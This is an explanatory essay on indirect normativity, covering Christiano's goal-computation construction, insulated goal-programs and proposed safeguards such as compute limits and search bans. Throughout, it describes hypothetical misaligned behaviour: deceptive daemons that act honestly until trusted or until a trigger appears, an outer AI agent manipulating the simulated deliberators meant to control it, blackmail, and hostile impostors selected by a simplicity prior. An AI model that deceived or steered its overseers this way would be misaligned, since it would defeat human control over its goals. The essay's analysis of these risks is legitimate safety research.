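# Safeguards against hostile processes inside goals defined by simulated deliberation

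## Goals defined by a simulated deliberation, and how they can be taken over

Indirect normativity is an approach to giving an artificial intelligence (AI) its values by specifying a process that would arrive at them, such as the reflection of a rational agent under idealised conditions, instead of writing the values down. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term, and EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines it along these lines. The approach is appealing because it hands the question of what people value to someone with more time and better tools. Nobody has yet answered that question in a form precise enough for a machine to pursue, and a very capable machine that pursued a faulty answer could do enormous harm.

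One version uses a *goal computation*, a fully specified mathematical computation whose output defines what an AI should pursue, whether or not anyone ever runs it. Inside it, a simulated person or group of people, the *deliberators*, think for a very long time with very powerful computers, and their conclusion settles the output. The AI in the real world that takes its goal from this output is the *outer agent*. The goal computation may contain a *malign subprocess*, a part that pursues its own ends and tries to steer the output toward them. If this subprocess, rather than the deliberators' judgment, determines the output, the result is a *hijacking*, and the outer agent will diligently pursue the wrong goal.

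### A brain, a computer and a number

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano published the best-known construction of this kind in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (April 2012). He did not think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but to his knowledge it was the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without any caveats. The construction has three parts, H, T and U.

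H is a mathematical model of one person's brain, and the designers can define it without building a working brain emulation. They collect high-resolution data about a real person, such as neuroimaging, and define H as the simplest system that would match the data. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises the step in much the same way. Finding the simplest system would take a brute-force search through an astronomical number of candidates, but the definition can include this search even if nobody could ever carry it out.

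T is an idealised computer with no limit on its memory or running time. This is the easy part to specify: the textbook definition of a Turing machine with an input tape would do, and so would a formal description of the Python language with unlimited memory. The construction lets H interact with T, much as a person uses a terminal. (Whether anyone should have quite that much computing power is a matter of dispute.)

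U is the number this process finally outputs. The person does not have to answer in the state they were in when scanned. Using T, they would probably first create a pleasant place to live and work, and then a community of copies of themselves, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of Earth-like worlds to work with. That community can spend centuries on the question before anyone reports a value.

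Suppose a team scans a researcher and defines an AI's goal using a simulation of her. The simulated researcher is in a plain room with a terminal to an unbounded computer and a note explaining the purpose of the exercise. She can take as long as she likes and build whatever she wants. At the end she must output one number between 0 and 1, and the AI, in the real world, will act to make that number as high as possible.

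A utility function is normally a rule that assigns a value to each possible state of the world. Christiano uses this form in *Indirect decision theory*, writing U(w) for the utility of a world w. In the 2012 construction, U is instead a single number, defined by a computation that takes no inputs. This raises the questions of how the outer agent can know anything about a number it cannot compute, and how its behaviour could affect that number.

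### Reasoning about a number that nobody computes

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical blog post, compares U to the number n of primes below 2^(2^100). The definition of n fits on one line, but no one will ever count the primes. The prime number theorem implies that roughly one whole number in 9 × 10^29 is prime around 2^(2^100), so n can be estimated with a tiny relative error, but nobody can tell whether n is odd or even. The comparison is useful because it shows that a person can know a good deal about a fixed mathematical quantity, and even base decisions on it, without running the computation that defines it.

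The outer agent is supposed to relate to U in a similar way. It needs well-founded beliefs about which kinds of conduct the researcher would score well or badly, but it does not need to know what she will think in her nine-hundredth year. Some of these beliefs look easy to form. People who read the definition can tell that she is unlikely to reward an AI for torturing anyone. If the outer agent can do any reasoning that people can, it can tell this too, and it will refrain from torture long before it has worked out anything subtle about ethics.

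An early objection concerned that "if". Suppose the definition contained a cryptographic hash of the scan data instead of the data itself, along with an instruction to recover the data by brute force. A hash is a short fingerprint from which nobody can in practice recover the original. If the hash is long enough to rule out collisions, H is mathematically the same as before. People who know where the hash came from can still tell that torture would score badly, but an agent that has only the formal definition can't, unless it breaks the hash. Raw neuroimaging data is surely easier to interpret than a hash, but it is unclear how much easier it would be for an AI that starts out with modest hardware. One reply was that the agent could notice how well humans predict one another and borrow their models, or ask them. The critic doubted that asking would help, because nobody knows how to define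 a word like "torture" formally, and the scheme was meant to avoid that problem.

The definition allows the outer agent to run the computation but doesn't require it to. An agent that found no shortcut might therefore convert a great deal of the world into computers to try to run it.

A malign subprocess in a goal computation can hijack the goal without ever running on a physical machine. If the outer agent concludes that such a subprocess would determine U, the agent has reason to serve the subprocess's ends. Likewise, a safeguard inside the computation works through what the outer agent can infer about it.

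### How a fixed number can reward good conduct

U is as fixed as the number of primes below some bound, but the outer agent can still sensibly try to raise it because the deliberators can model that agent. Let A be the outer agent's decision procedure. The researcher, or the civilisation she has built by then, uses T to simulate A in its surroundings, sees that it chooses some action a, judges the action, and outputs a score f(a). Then U = f(A()), where A() is the action A chooses. U therefore depends partly on the agent's own choice, which the agent does not know before making it.

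Suppose the researcher would output 0.9 if the AI protects people and leaves them free to run their lives, and 0.1 if it seizes everything for itself. The AI can reason that any accurate simulation of its decision procedure will make the same choice it does, so protecting people goes with U = 0.9 and seizing everything with U = 0.1. It then protects people. This works only if the AI treats its decision as settling the output of every computation that runs the same procedure. A theory that recommends this reasoning is usually called updateless decision theory. An agent that considered only the physical effects of its actions would find that no action changes U, so it would have no reason to prefer one to another.

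This gives the deliberators fine control. They do not have to write out human values in full, only to recognise good conduct when they see it in simulation. They could, for example, give high numbers only if the AI replaces itself with a different and better sort of agent. Some readers have described this as a trade between two parties who never meet. The AI cares only about a number in an abstract computation. The deliberators determine that number, and in return the AI acts in the real world, which they care about but can influence only through the number.

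One objection is that people in a sealed computation may not know enough about the real world to do the scoring. Any workable definition may have to include observation, in which case no abstract map that the deliberators draw from inside will be good enough. The construction relies on T here, since with unlimited computing power one can simulate worlds like Earth and look for the AI in them, but an unlimited search through possible worlds is itself dangerous.

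### The insulated goal-program

A second form of the idea, called the *insulated goal-program*, dates from 2022. It separates the task of building a very capable AI whose basic goal is to run a particular program from the task of writing that program so that running it produces something of value.

The program is "insulated" in the sense that the AI's goal is to run it as written. The AI gains nothing by tampering with it, so whatever lives inside need not defend itself against a hostile superintelligence outside. The simplest way to secure this is to make the program fully deterministic and give it no input. Ideally, though, it would receive the state of the world from before the AI began to change it, to give it some connection to actual people. The proposal openly accepts that the AI will very likely turn everything within reach into computing hardware for the program, leaving humanity,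 or at least its values, to survive only inside it.

In the 2012 construction, the good outcome is supposed to happen in the physical world, and the outer agent reasons about a computation that may never run. With a goal-program, the aim is to run the computation, and the good outcome can happen inside it. The program could be a pleasant simulated world or a procedure that searches for one. It could also contain simulated researchers who work on AI alignment for as long as they need, which would make it a goal computation with deliberators in it, much like the room with the terminal.

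Critics pointed out that the obvious ingredient for such a program is an emulated person, which probably will not exist before advanced AI does. They added that nobody knows how to give an AI the goal of running a given program, or in what form the program should pass a goal to the AI. On the first of these two problems, one defender cited infra-Bayesian physicalism, a mathematical theory of agents whose loss function already concerns which programs run. The same defender warned that the simulation's inhabitants would have to be careful not to create an unaligned AI that takes over their world from within. The program's insulation stops the outer agent from interfering with it but does not protect it from threats that arise inside.

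### Three points of entry

Much can go wrong in the researcher's room without an attacker. After ten years alone she might grow resentful, or fall ill, and answer out of spite. She might spend her time on the endless entertainment the computer can supply and never get round to the question. On realising that she exists only hypothetically, she might revise her views about how much hypothetical people matter, and if her values turn out to be largely selfish, she might instruct the AI to favour her simulated community over the people outside. In all these cases her judgment fails or changes, whereas in a hijacking it may be sound and still not determine the answer. The two kinds of problem can overlap, since a lonely and bored researcher is presumably easier to manipulate, but the remedies differ. Company and a decent environment help against these problems of judgment but do little against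 an adversary who is cleverer than everyone in the room.

Such an adversary can get in by three routes.

**The deliberators build or run it themselves.** The researcher has an unbounded computer and a hard problem, so she will be tempted to let the computer find the answer. She might have it try every program up to some enormous length and return the one that scores highest on a set of test questions in ethics. This is a *nested search*, meaning a search over programs, plans or worlds that runs inside the goal computation and whose results someone then uses. The winning program may score well because it understands ethics, or because it is a mind with other aims that can work out which answers the test rewards.

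*Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* makes the corresponding point about searching through possible futures. Siren worlds are futures that meet the searcher's criteria and would attract anyone who inspected them, but are in fact extremely bad. They already exist among the possible futures, so an unconstrained search will eventually find them even if nobody designed them. The post names Christiano's scheme as the inspiration for the idea, because the scheme invites this kind of search.

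**The outer agent influences deliberators who model it.** The scoring mechanism requires the researcher to find out what the AI would do, and the direct way is to simulate it. The simulation puts a powerful optimiser on her computer, optimising for a high score and in contact with her as she chooses that score. The AI may also be able to influence her without any contact. If it can predict how she would respond to its different policies, it can search for one that, when she predicts it, leads her to give a high score for something easy. It then begins to control the researcher who was meant to control it.

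In the discussion of the 2012 proposal, one participant described this situation as an AI box in reverse, because the program that defines the goal should keep the AI out instead of in. That is a reason to use a program that takes no input and outputs its result blindly. On this view, running the outer agent inside the program is dangerous in the same way as running any other unsafe AI there, and raises no separate problem. The reply was that the deliberators must eventually let the agent in, once they are capable enough to do it safely, because that is how they control it. It is still disputed whether they should ever be allowed to run the outer agent. A deterministic goal-program that gives its inhabitants no reason to model the AI outside seems less exposed to this risk than Christiano's construction, which depends on modelling to work.

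Threats are a special case. In 2013 the forum post *an argument against indirect normativity* reported a problem with combining the scheme and blackmail between minds that model each other. The post withheld the details because the forum had banned the topic, but it stated that Christiano had agreed the problem was serious. One respondent thought the vulnerability had little to do with indirect normativity, since a remote blackmailer could take over many kinds of AI whose designers had not prepared for it. Another, who favoured a variant with human-designed emulations, argued that the simulated team can notice any problem that people can notice now, and can refuse to bargain until it understands bargaining. That seems fair, but safety then depends on the team recognising the danger before it models anyone who might threaten it. The same respondent thought it more plausible that the outer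 agent, rather than the team, would lose such a contest and abandon the goal computation.

**The prior picks out something hostile from the start.** A *prior* assigns weights to hypotheses before any evidence comes in. A *simplicity prior* gives more weight to hypotheses that a short program can express. The standard example is the universal prior, also known as the Solomonoff prior. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* introduces it as the set of all Turing machines that output strings without any input, weighted according to the length of each machine's description. In the usual formulation, a description of L bits gets a weight proportional to 2^(−L), so each additional bit halves the weight.

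A program's length depends on the *reference machine*, the computer or programming language used to measure it. Suppose that a faithful model of the researcher's brain takes 1,000,000 bits on some reference machine, and that an impostor program which matches the scan equally well takes 1,000,030. The faithful model outweighs the impostor by 2^30, or about a billion to one. On another reference machine, whose built-in instructions happen to suit the impostor, the impostor may be shorter and the odds may favor it instead. Theorists often ignore the choice of machine because switching between two universal machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program, roughly the length of a translator from one to the other. That constant stops mattering with endless data, but the scan is finite, and a difference of only 30 bits determined which program was favored in the example.

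Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, described how an impostor could take the human's place, four months before he published the construction. If the laws of a universe are short to write down, the simplest description of some human data may be a description of that whole universe together with a pointer to a place in it, in which case the definition has failed to isolate the human. The pointer might even lead to agents with vast resources who simulate the person and the experiment, reproduce the data exactly, and from then on supply whatever behaviour suits them. H is defined as the simplest system that matches the data, so if the agents' system is the simplest, it becomes H and the researcher never takes part in the deliberation. Hostile simulators can compete in the same way in designs that use a prior to infer what a deliberator would answer. How likely they are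 to win is contested.

### Two tests for a safeguard

Most of the proposed protections limit computing power, the freedom to search, contact between copies, or the range of permitted outputs. Such limits could also remove what made the deliberation worth consulting. The researcher's answer is worth more than a guess by the team that scanned her because she has time and tools that they lack, can call on other minds, and can correct her mistakes, while remaining someone whose judgment they had reason to trust. Replacing the unbounded computer with a pocket calculator would rule out nearly every dangerous search, but it would also leave her with so little help that the team might as well have asked her before the scan.

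*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that seemingly technical choices about the simulation are in fact choices about what matters in ethical reasoning. One is whether the model of the brain should include hunger, which makes people less charitable and less clear-headed but may also be a basis for their sympathy with those who suffer. Another is how long the simulation should run. The post is about the basic construction, not the safeguards, but its argument applies to them too. For example, a rule that bars the researcher from creating other minds protects her from hostile ones, but it also settles that she will think about ethics alone.

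The other test is whether the safeguard forces an attacker to overcome something new or leaves another part of the goal computation open to attack. A strict limit on what the researcher may run does not hinder simulators whom the prior selected in her place, since they never needed her terminal. Forcing the attacker to change routes can still be an improvement if the remaining route is harder to use, so the test must cover what the attacker now needs as well as whether any opening is left.

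One suggestion in the 2012 discussion was that the AI could ask the simulated person which prior to use, since the choice is delicate and that person would have so much time to think and would be wiser than the designers. This would move the risk to an earlier step, because the AI would already have needed a prior to identify the person from the scan data. If an impostor had been selected at that step, the AI would be asking the impostor which prior to use.

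## Limits on the deliberators' computing power

Any nested search the researcher launches would run on the unbounded computer in her room, so an obvious precaution is to give her a weaker one. Designers could limit each program call by stopping any program after a fixed number of steps. They could limit total computation (all the steps the deliberators ever use) or memory (how much data the computer can hold at once). Or they could leave the computer unbounded and limit subjective time, which is how long the deliberators live and think.

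### What each limit would stop

A limit on each call mainly guards against accidents. If the researcher starts a program that would never finish, she eventually gets her terminal back. The limit does much less to stop a search she wants to run, because the program can save its progress before the cutoff and she can resume it with another call. At one call per second, she could make about 3.2 billion calls in a century. If programs can start further calls themselves, the total number of calls has no such limit.

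A limit on total computation closes this gap and is very effective against brute force. Suppose the limit is 3 × 10^27 steps and testing one candidate program takes a million steps. The researcher can then test 3 × 10^21 candidates, enough to cover every program of up to about 70 bits, or roughly nine characters of text. Each additional bit doubles the number of candidates, so a limit a thousand times higher would extend the search by only ten bits. But people build AI systems by training, which starts with one program and improves it in small steps. This takes far less computation than testing every possible program, so a limit that makes brute force hopeless may still leave plenty for training.

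Memory limits have nearly the opposite effect. A brute-force search needs little memory because it can try one candidate at a time and keep only the best so far. An emulated brain or a large simulated world needs a great deal. A memory limit too small for an emulated brain would prevent the researcher from copying herself onto the computer. It would also keep out any malign subprocess as large as an emulated brain, but nobody knows how small a dangerous mind could be.

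A limit on subjective time does more to protect the simulated person than to keep hostile programs from running on her computer. A shorter simulation leaves less time for resentment, illness or slow manipulation. But someone with five minutes and an unbounded computer can still start a search through every program of up to a million bits, and she has more reason to do so than someone with a century to think.

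Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes a scheme that limits human time. Each human worker has 15 minutes to solve a short task, and an algorithm f(x, n) must solve a larger task x with at most n calls to workers. About 3.5 million calls would add up to a century of work, yet nobody would work for long enough to grow lonely or change their values. But the question has to break down into 15-minute pieces, and Ought warns that the simplest mechanisms of this kind are not enough on their own for non-trivial problems. The number n counts only calls to workers, so it doesn't limit what the algorithm computes between calls.

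Short sessions also protect less well against a clever adversary than against ordinary bad influences. In a discussion of similar schemes, one participant guessed that hardly any naturally occurring page of text could corrupt a reader's values within an hour, but thought that a really powerful reasoner could write one that did.

### Infinite loops and expensive programs

Christiano considered a limit on program calls in 2012 for a more mundane reason. The researcher might accidentally hang the terminal with an infinite loop, and the definition would then never produce a number. He wanted to make this unlikely, but he said a complete safety net would run into unresolvable problems of self-reference.

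One reader asked why the researcher couldn't just kill the program and start again, as people do when Python hangs. Christiano replied that people do this because the program has taken more than a few seconds, not because they have detected an infinite loop. The idealised computer T could have a similar rule that let the researcher run anything taking less than, say, a million years. But he ultimately wanted her to be able to run subroutines requiring any amount of computation, which is impossible under a rule that stops every computation after a fixed number of steps.

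The self-reference problem is the halting problem. Suppose a program could determine whether any given program eventually halts. Someone could then write a program that applies this test to itself, then loops forever if the test predicts halting and halts if the test predicts looping. The test would be wrong about that program, so no such test exists. A *halting oracle* is an imaginary device that gives the right answer for every ordinary program. It avoids the contradiction because it does not cover programs that use the oracle.

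Another reader suggested keeping the step limit but giving T an instruction that calls a halting oracle, with each call counting as one step. This gives the researcher access to the results of very long computations. If she wants the result of a program P that would run for 10^100 steps, she can write a short program that runs P and halts only if the first bit of the result is 1. She then asks the oracle whether this program would halt, without running it. She can get each of the other bits with a similar query, so a 1,000-bit result takes about 1,000 queries no matter how long P would have run.

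The compromise fails as a limit on hostile programs for the same reason. There are more than 10^300 programs of 1,000 bits, so no realistic budget would allow a brute-force search through them. With the oracle, the researcher can ask whether any program beginning with 0 passes her tests, use the answer to fix the first bit, and repeat the process for each remaining bit. After about 1,000 queries she has a program that passes, which may be a mind that has worked out what the tests reward. A malign subprocess already on the computer could use the same method to find a message that would persuade her, if it had a model of her to test messages on. A message of 10,000 characters would take about 80,000 queries, which is within a limit of a million steps. The oracle would also let the deliberators calculate the universal prior to any precision, which no ordinary computer can do, and the result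 would include any hostile hypotheses that the prior favours.

The reader who suggested the oracle accepted that it would make U harder for the outer agent to reason about, but thought the added difficulty was small compared with that of the original proposal. That seems plausible if the alternative is an unbounded computer, since nobody could run that version either. The oracle adds more difficulty if the alternative is a strict limit on total computation, because under such a limit the outer agent might be able to run the whole goal computation and get the answer directly.

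A memory limit can prevent hanging without an oracle. A deterministic program with M bits of memory has at most 2^M possible states, so if it runs for more than 2^M steps, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. T can therefore stop it without interrupting a program that would have finished. However, one gigabyte of memory allows about 2^(8 × 10^9) steps, which is still enough to search through 1,000-bit programs.

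### The cost of a century of thought

A limit on total computation is useful only if it leaves the deliberators enough to think but too little to build a dangerous AI. Estimates of the brain's computing power give a rough idea of whether such a limit exists.

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) that emulating the brain as a network of spiking neurons would take about 10^18 operations per second, and that a more detailed electrophysiological model would take about 10^22. For comparison, the largest training run for which the research organisation Epoch AI had published an estimate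 by September 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 operations in total. More recent runs are probably larger.

A century is about 3.2 × 10^9 seconds, which gives the following costs for one person:

| Operations per second | Cost of a century | Thinking time for 5 × 10^26 operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^15 | 3 × 10^24 | about 16,000 years |
| 10^18 | 3 × 10^27 | about 16 years |
| 10^22 | 3 × 10^31 | about 14 hours |

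If simulating a person takes 10^18 operations per second, enough computation for one person to think for a century would also be enough for six training runs of that size. If it takes 10^15, a useful limit appears possible. A total of 10^25 operations would let three people think for a century each, but would be only one fiftieth of what the training run needs.

I would not put much weight on that gap, however.

 

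The lower figure is for matching what a brain can do, whereas the goal computation needs a faithful model of one particular person, which may take far more computing power. The training figure reflects the methods of 2025, and the deliberators would have a century to find more efficient ones. A human child shows how much more efficient they could be. If an artificial mind ran at the same rate as the researcher and learned as efficiently as a child, raising it to the age of twenty would take a fifth as much computation as her century of thought, whether that rate was 10^15, 10^18 or any other. A single limit on the total computation for her thinking and her tools can therefore rule out only inefficient ways of making a mind like hers.

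Separate budgets work better: the designers could limit only the researcher's computer and let her emulation run for the full century without counting against that limit. At 10^9 operations per second, the computer would perform about 3 × 10^18 operations in a century, less than a hundred-millionth of the training run. She could not build a modern AI system with that by any known method, but she would still have a calculator, a library and a decent programming environment.

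The limit also takes away much of what the unbounded computer was for. The deliberator's entire budget would run one emulated colleague, at 10^15 operations per second, for less than an hour, so she could not create a community or simulate Earth-like worlds. The designers would have to scan a whole team in advance. One advantage is that no single person would have to create and organise a society of emulations while keeping everyone's values intact, which a critic in 2012 thought was far too hard. But every additional scan adds another chance that the prior will select an impostor, a risk that calls for separate safeguards such as penalties on the running time of hypotheses. The deliberators' own ability also matters more when their tools are weak. One early reader worried that, even with the unbounded computer, the scheme would fail if the person scanned fell below some threshold of intelligence.

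A weak computer also changes how the deliberators can control the outer agent. They can no longer simulate it and score its actions, because it will probably be far larger than anything they can run. They could instead write a rule that scores each possible action. But if the limit covers only computation in the room, the rule can require unlimited computation. A tired team might define the score as whatever the best program of up to 1,000 bits would give, which would put the dangerous search back into the definition of the goal without using any of the team's allotted computation. The limit therefore also has to cover the computation needed to evaluate the rule.

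Limiting the goal computation makes it easier for the outer agent to use. One critic of the unbounded version suspected that, for fundamental reasons, it was infeasible to build an agent to pursue a goal that took so much computation. A computation of 10^24 to 10^28 operations is close to the scale of existing training runs, so the agent might simply run it. However, an emulation has to proceed in sequence, which limits how much adding machines would speed it up.

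### Limits that the deliberators can raise

The designers could start the team with a weak computer and let it move to stronger ones as it learns to use them safely. The 2012 suggestion to let the outer agent in only once that is safe follows the same pattern. One participant in that discussion said that the initial principles should allow fundamental correction but had to be good enough for the research to succeed.

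Suppose the team starts with a total of 10^18 operations and may multiply it by a thousand every ten years. The total would exceed the training run of 5 × 10^26 operations only after the third increase, so the team would have thirty years to study the dangers of AI before it could train a system that large. It could also stop earlier if it had answered the question. For a careful team, this schedule looks clearly better than having an unbounded computer on the first day.

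The limit is most vulnerable when the team decides whether to raise it. A malign subprocess that fits within an early budget doesn't need to control the final answer yet. It can be helpful and honest until the team trusts it, then recommend an increase and wait. A fixed timetable would prevent it from hurrying the team, but the limit would rise even if the team wasn't ready. Requiring both a minimum wait and a vote is safer than requiring only one, and the team should also be able to lower the limit permanently.

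Even so, the risk accumulates. If each of ten increases carried a 2% chance of a fatal mistake, the chance of at least one would be about 18%. The chance per increase could fall as the team learns, or rise as the programs become more capable. Staging the increases helps only if the team's understanding grows faster than the danger, which the designers would have to judge before the deliberation began.

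### Choosing when to stop

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that Christiano's construction merely replaces the question "what is right and wrong?" with "how long do we run the simulation?". People have thought about the first question for thousands of years, but it is hard to see who would have reliable intuitions about the second. If the researcher would favour one policy after ten years of deliberation and another after a thousand, whoever sets the time limit chooses between the policies, probably without knowing it.

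The post concedes that her views might stabilise in the long run, and then any sufficiently late stopping point would give the same answer. This could depend on other features of the simulation, such as whether the environment periodically puts her under stress. The post also compares the deliberation to a search for the highest point in a landscape. The best answer might be like a beacon visible from every smaller hill, so that anyone with enough time would find it, but the post does not consider this certain enough to risk the future on. Settling on a worse answer could do great harm, because a powerful AI that optimises for a slightly wrong goal may act quite differently from one with the right goal.

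In a later discussion, Christiano described his approach as letting the reflection continue long enough that one would expect it to have converged adequately. The exact stopping time then matters less, and the designers need only set a generous maximum. This approach does not help them detect hijacking, because a malign subprocess that had taken control could give the same answer for a million years.

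The designers also have to decide what U is if time runs out. Suppose they set it to 0, and the outer agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the researcher will answer in time, a 1% chance that a malign subprocess will answer in her place, and a 98% chance that nobody will answer. If nobody answers, U is 0 whatever the agent does, so that possibility doesn't affect its decision. The agent therefore gives the malign subprocess as much weight as the researcher. If a longer limit raised her chance of answering to 90% and left the chance of hijacking at 1%, her judgment would count ninety times as much as the subprocess's. A tighter time limit can increase a hijacker's influence over the agent without making hijacking more likely.

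## Bans on program searches and AI systems inside the simulation

Under a computing limit, the researcher can still run anything that fits within it. Designers could instead give her as much computing power as she wants and forbid the uses that look dangerous, especially nested searches and AI systems, including the outer agent.

### How a search for good advice finds an enemy

The researcher looks for an adviser on ethics by trying a great many programs and keeping the one that scores best on test questions. She then acts on its answer to a question she can't settle herself. The program may be a mind with other aims that answers well only until she has chosen it, even though each step she takes looks harmless.

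*Open question* (Christiano, 2018) describes the same problem in prediction. Someone searches for an algorithm that has predicted well in the past and uses it to predict the future. The search may return what Christiano calls a daemon, a reasoner with its own goals that predicts well, perhaps because it has realised that only good predictors survive. When conditions change, its "predictions" may start to serve those goals. Such a daemon is a malign subprocess if it arises inside a goal computation.

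A longer test doesn't help much if the program can tell the test from real use. The Alignment Newsletter, in which Rohin Shah summarises alignment research, gives the example of an agent that behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a published product of two very large primes. An ordinary tester can't produce those factors. The researcher could compute them easily on an unbounded computer and add them to the test, but a program could wait for countless other signals. One that is hard to remove is that she doesn't know the answer to the question she really cares about.

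Evan Hubinger explains in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) why a search that favours short programs might select hostile ones. Some very powerful optimisers have short descriptions, because a simple goal and a simple planning method take few bits to specify and the optimiser's power comes from computation. The shortest program that does well on a hard enough task is probably one of these. Many of them would benefit from being selected, and few simple goals match the researcher's. Hubinger cautions that the argument does not straightforwardly apply to actual machine learning. It fits the researcher's room better, because even an extremely wasteful optimiser is practical to run there. Christiano is also fairly convinced that daemons are a real problem for the universal prior, which he attributes to an excess of computing power.

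Tamsin Leake, who proposed the insulated goal-program, did not ban program searches. In 2022 Leake listed them among the useful parts of a goal-program, but warned that they can find "demons". Under Leake's rule, anyone who uses a search's output must either fully sanitise what they use, by cutting it down to something that cannot do harm, or make the search skip hostile programs, which requires a way to recognise them.

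One of Leake's own sketches shows how hard that could be. In it, neural networks with a rough version of human values would judge an endless series of simulated worlds and keep the ones that seemed good. Leake considered this potentially quite vulnerable to worlds full of demons. In a variant, emulated people or other networks supervise from a level above and can abort the process. This supervision helps only if the supervisors are harder to fool than the judges.

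### Siren worlds and the size of a search

A search can also go wrong without finding a hostile mind, as Stuart Armstrong's work on siren worlds shows. Siren worlds hide something terrible, but what he calls marketing worlds need not hide anything. They rank highest purely because they impress whoever inspects them so well. Armstrong imagines two superintelligences whose worlds compete for a high score. One world contains happy, independent people, and the other contains puppets that its superintelligence can make do or appear to feel anything. The puppets will probably score higher, because people who really are happy don't spend all their time demonstrating it.

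Adding checks doesn't remove the problem. If the researcher filters worlds by a summary score, then runs an automated test, then inspects the remaining worlds herself, the world she selects will be the one that does best against all three checks combined.

Armstrong proposes searching less. Siren and marketing worlds have to meet very specific conditions, so they should be rare, and someone who picks at random among the acceptable worlds, or takes the first acceptable one, will probably miss them. Suppose one world in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is a trap. A random sample of 10^110 worlds would contain about 10^10 acceptable ones and have about a one in 10^10 chance of containing any traps. A search through every possible world would include the traps, and ranking the results would put them at the top.

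Armstrong also suggests choosing only among the results of 25 important yes-or-no decisions. That gives 2^25 worlds, or about 33 million, which is probably too few to include a trap unless one of the decisions switches on an AI that itself optimises for passing inspection.

This suggests limiting the number of candidates the researcher can try instead of banning searches completely. But the right limit depends on the real fractions, which nobody knows. The sample also has to be random. If she tries programs from shortest to longest and stops at the first one that passes, then by Hubinger's argument she may find a short hostile optimiser first, even though her search was small.

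There is also a moral case for banning searches over worlds. A participant in the 2012 discussion of Christiano's proposal argued that no moral person would look for Earth by simulating every possible world, because some of those worlds would be full of suffering. A conscientious researcher might therefore refuse to run the search even if the rules allowed it. She would then lose one of the ways she was supposed to find collaborators.

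### Banning forms or banning behaviour

To enforce a ban automatically, the designers need a rule that the computer can apply. They could allow the researcher to use only the operations on a fixed list, or they could let her run any program that doesn't behave in a goal-directed way.

A list of permitted operations is easy to enforce, since the computer only has to compare each request with the list. But the list has to consist of finished tools, because the simulated person can build a search out of addition, comparison, memory and loops. Requiring the number of repetitions of every loop to be fixed in advance would not prevent this, because she could still test every 1,000-bit program for a million steps. A safer list might contain a calculator, a text editor, a library and a proof checker, which only confirms proofs that someone has already written. It would leave out a theorem prover,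 because that searches for proofs.

A more flexible rule would ban any program that performs a search, but the designers would then need to define search. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) offers a definition. It calls a system an optimiser if the system internally searches through possible outputs, policies, plans or the like for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within it. This definition is mechanistic, meaning that it depends on what happens inside a program rather than on how the program behaves. Hubinger explains why he prefers mechanistic definitions to behavioural ones in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research.

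The definition is both too broad and too narrow to serve as the basis for a ban. It would probably rule out route planners and chess programs, which are no threat to the researcher. It would also let her run a program that looks up an earlier search's results in a table, although those results could be just as dangerous.

A ban on behaviour would allow the route planner and exclude the hostile table, but there is no general way to check whether a program complies. By Rice's theorem, if a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

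The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose a checker could determine whether any given program is capable of hostile behaviour. Given a known hostile program M and any program P, we can write a new program that runs P, ignores the result, and then does whatever M does. If P halts, the new program is hostile. If P runs forever, the new program never reaches the step where it acts like M, so it is harmless. The checker could therefore determine whether P halts, which no algorithm can do for every P.

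The theorem still allows a cautious checker that accepts only programs it can prove harmless, but this checker would reject many harmless programs, perhaps including most of the useful ones. The theorem no longer applies if the designers limit each program's running time and input length, because each program then has a finite number of possible behaviours and an unbounded computer could check them all.

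Even then, the researcher would need to know what to look for, and nobody has a formal definition of hostile or goal-directed behaviour. Christiano considers the vagueness of concepts like "daemon" the first and most serious difficulty in studying them. An honest adviser and a malign subprocess might write identical essays and differ only in what they do once she trusts them. The lack of a definition seems a deeper obstacle than Rice's theorem, since more computing power would not remove it.

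### Searches made of people

Even a perfect list of permitted programs does not control what people do with them. Suppose the list allows the researcher to run copies of herself. She could brief a million copies slightly differently, ask each for a proposal, and adopt the one she finds most convincing. Although every program she ran would be an emulation of someone the designers had approved, she would still have searched a million proposals for the one best at convincing her.

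A simulated community can run a search without anyone intending it. People pass on the ideas that impress them, with small changes. After several centuries, the most common ideas will be the ones that spread best, whether or not they are true. Journals, schools and elections can speed up this selection.

The worry becomes more serious in HCH, an idealised tree of people who answer questions by consulting further copies of the same arrangement. Shah's summary of Christiano's work on HCH raises the possibility of selection among ideas in a tree of 10^100 people. Natural selection produced human minds with their own aims, although nobody was trying to make them. Selection in the tree should be much stronger, so it could be quite dangerous.

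A tree that large could also carry out almost any program by hand, with each person doing a few steps. A smaller community could do far less computation this way. A million people each performing one simple operation per second would complete about 3 × 10^15 operations in a century, which a computer running at 10^9 operations per second would complete in five weeks. In a community of that size, the selection of ideas seems the greater danger, because each step can use all the abilities of a human mind.

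Designers can't ban this kind of search without banning most of the deliberation, because people make progress on hard questions largely by producing possible answers, comparing them and keeping the better ones. Designers could reduce the selection pressure by keeping the community small, or by having it choose at random among the proposals it finds acceptable instead of always adopting the most persuasive. Both measures would also slow the search for the best ideas.

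### Whether the deliberators may run the outer agent

In the 2012 dispute over running the outer agent, Christiano wanted to let the deliberators simulate it, so that they could watch it reason about them while they decided how to reward it.

His main opponent, who wanted to keep the agent out of the program, distinguished between the utility value and the people who prepare its definition. The agent is supposed to influence the value, since that is how it earns a high score, but it should not influence the people. In the same way, a student may raise her mark by answering well but should not influence the examiners as they write the marking scheme.

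Another participant doubted that this line was fundamental. The deliberators could output a rule for scoring the agent's conduct, or they could apply the rule themselves and output the score, with the same result. On this view, keeping the agent out is only a safety heuristic, which the deliberators may eventually drop.

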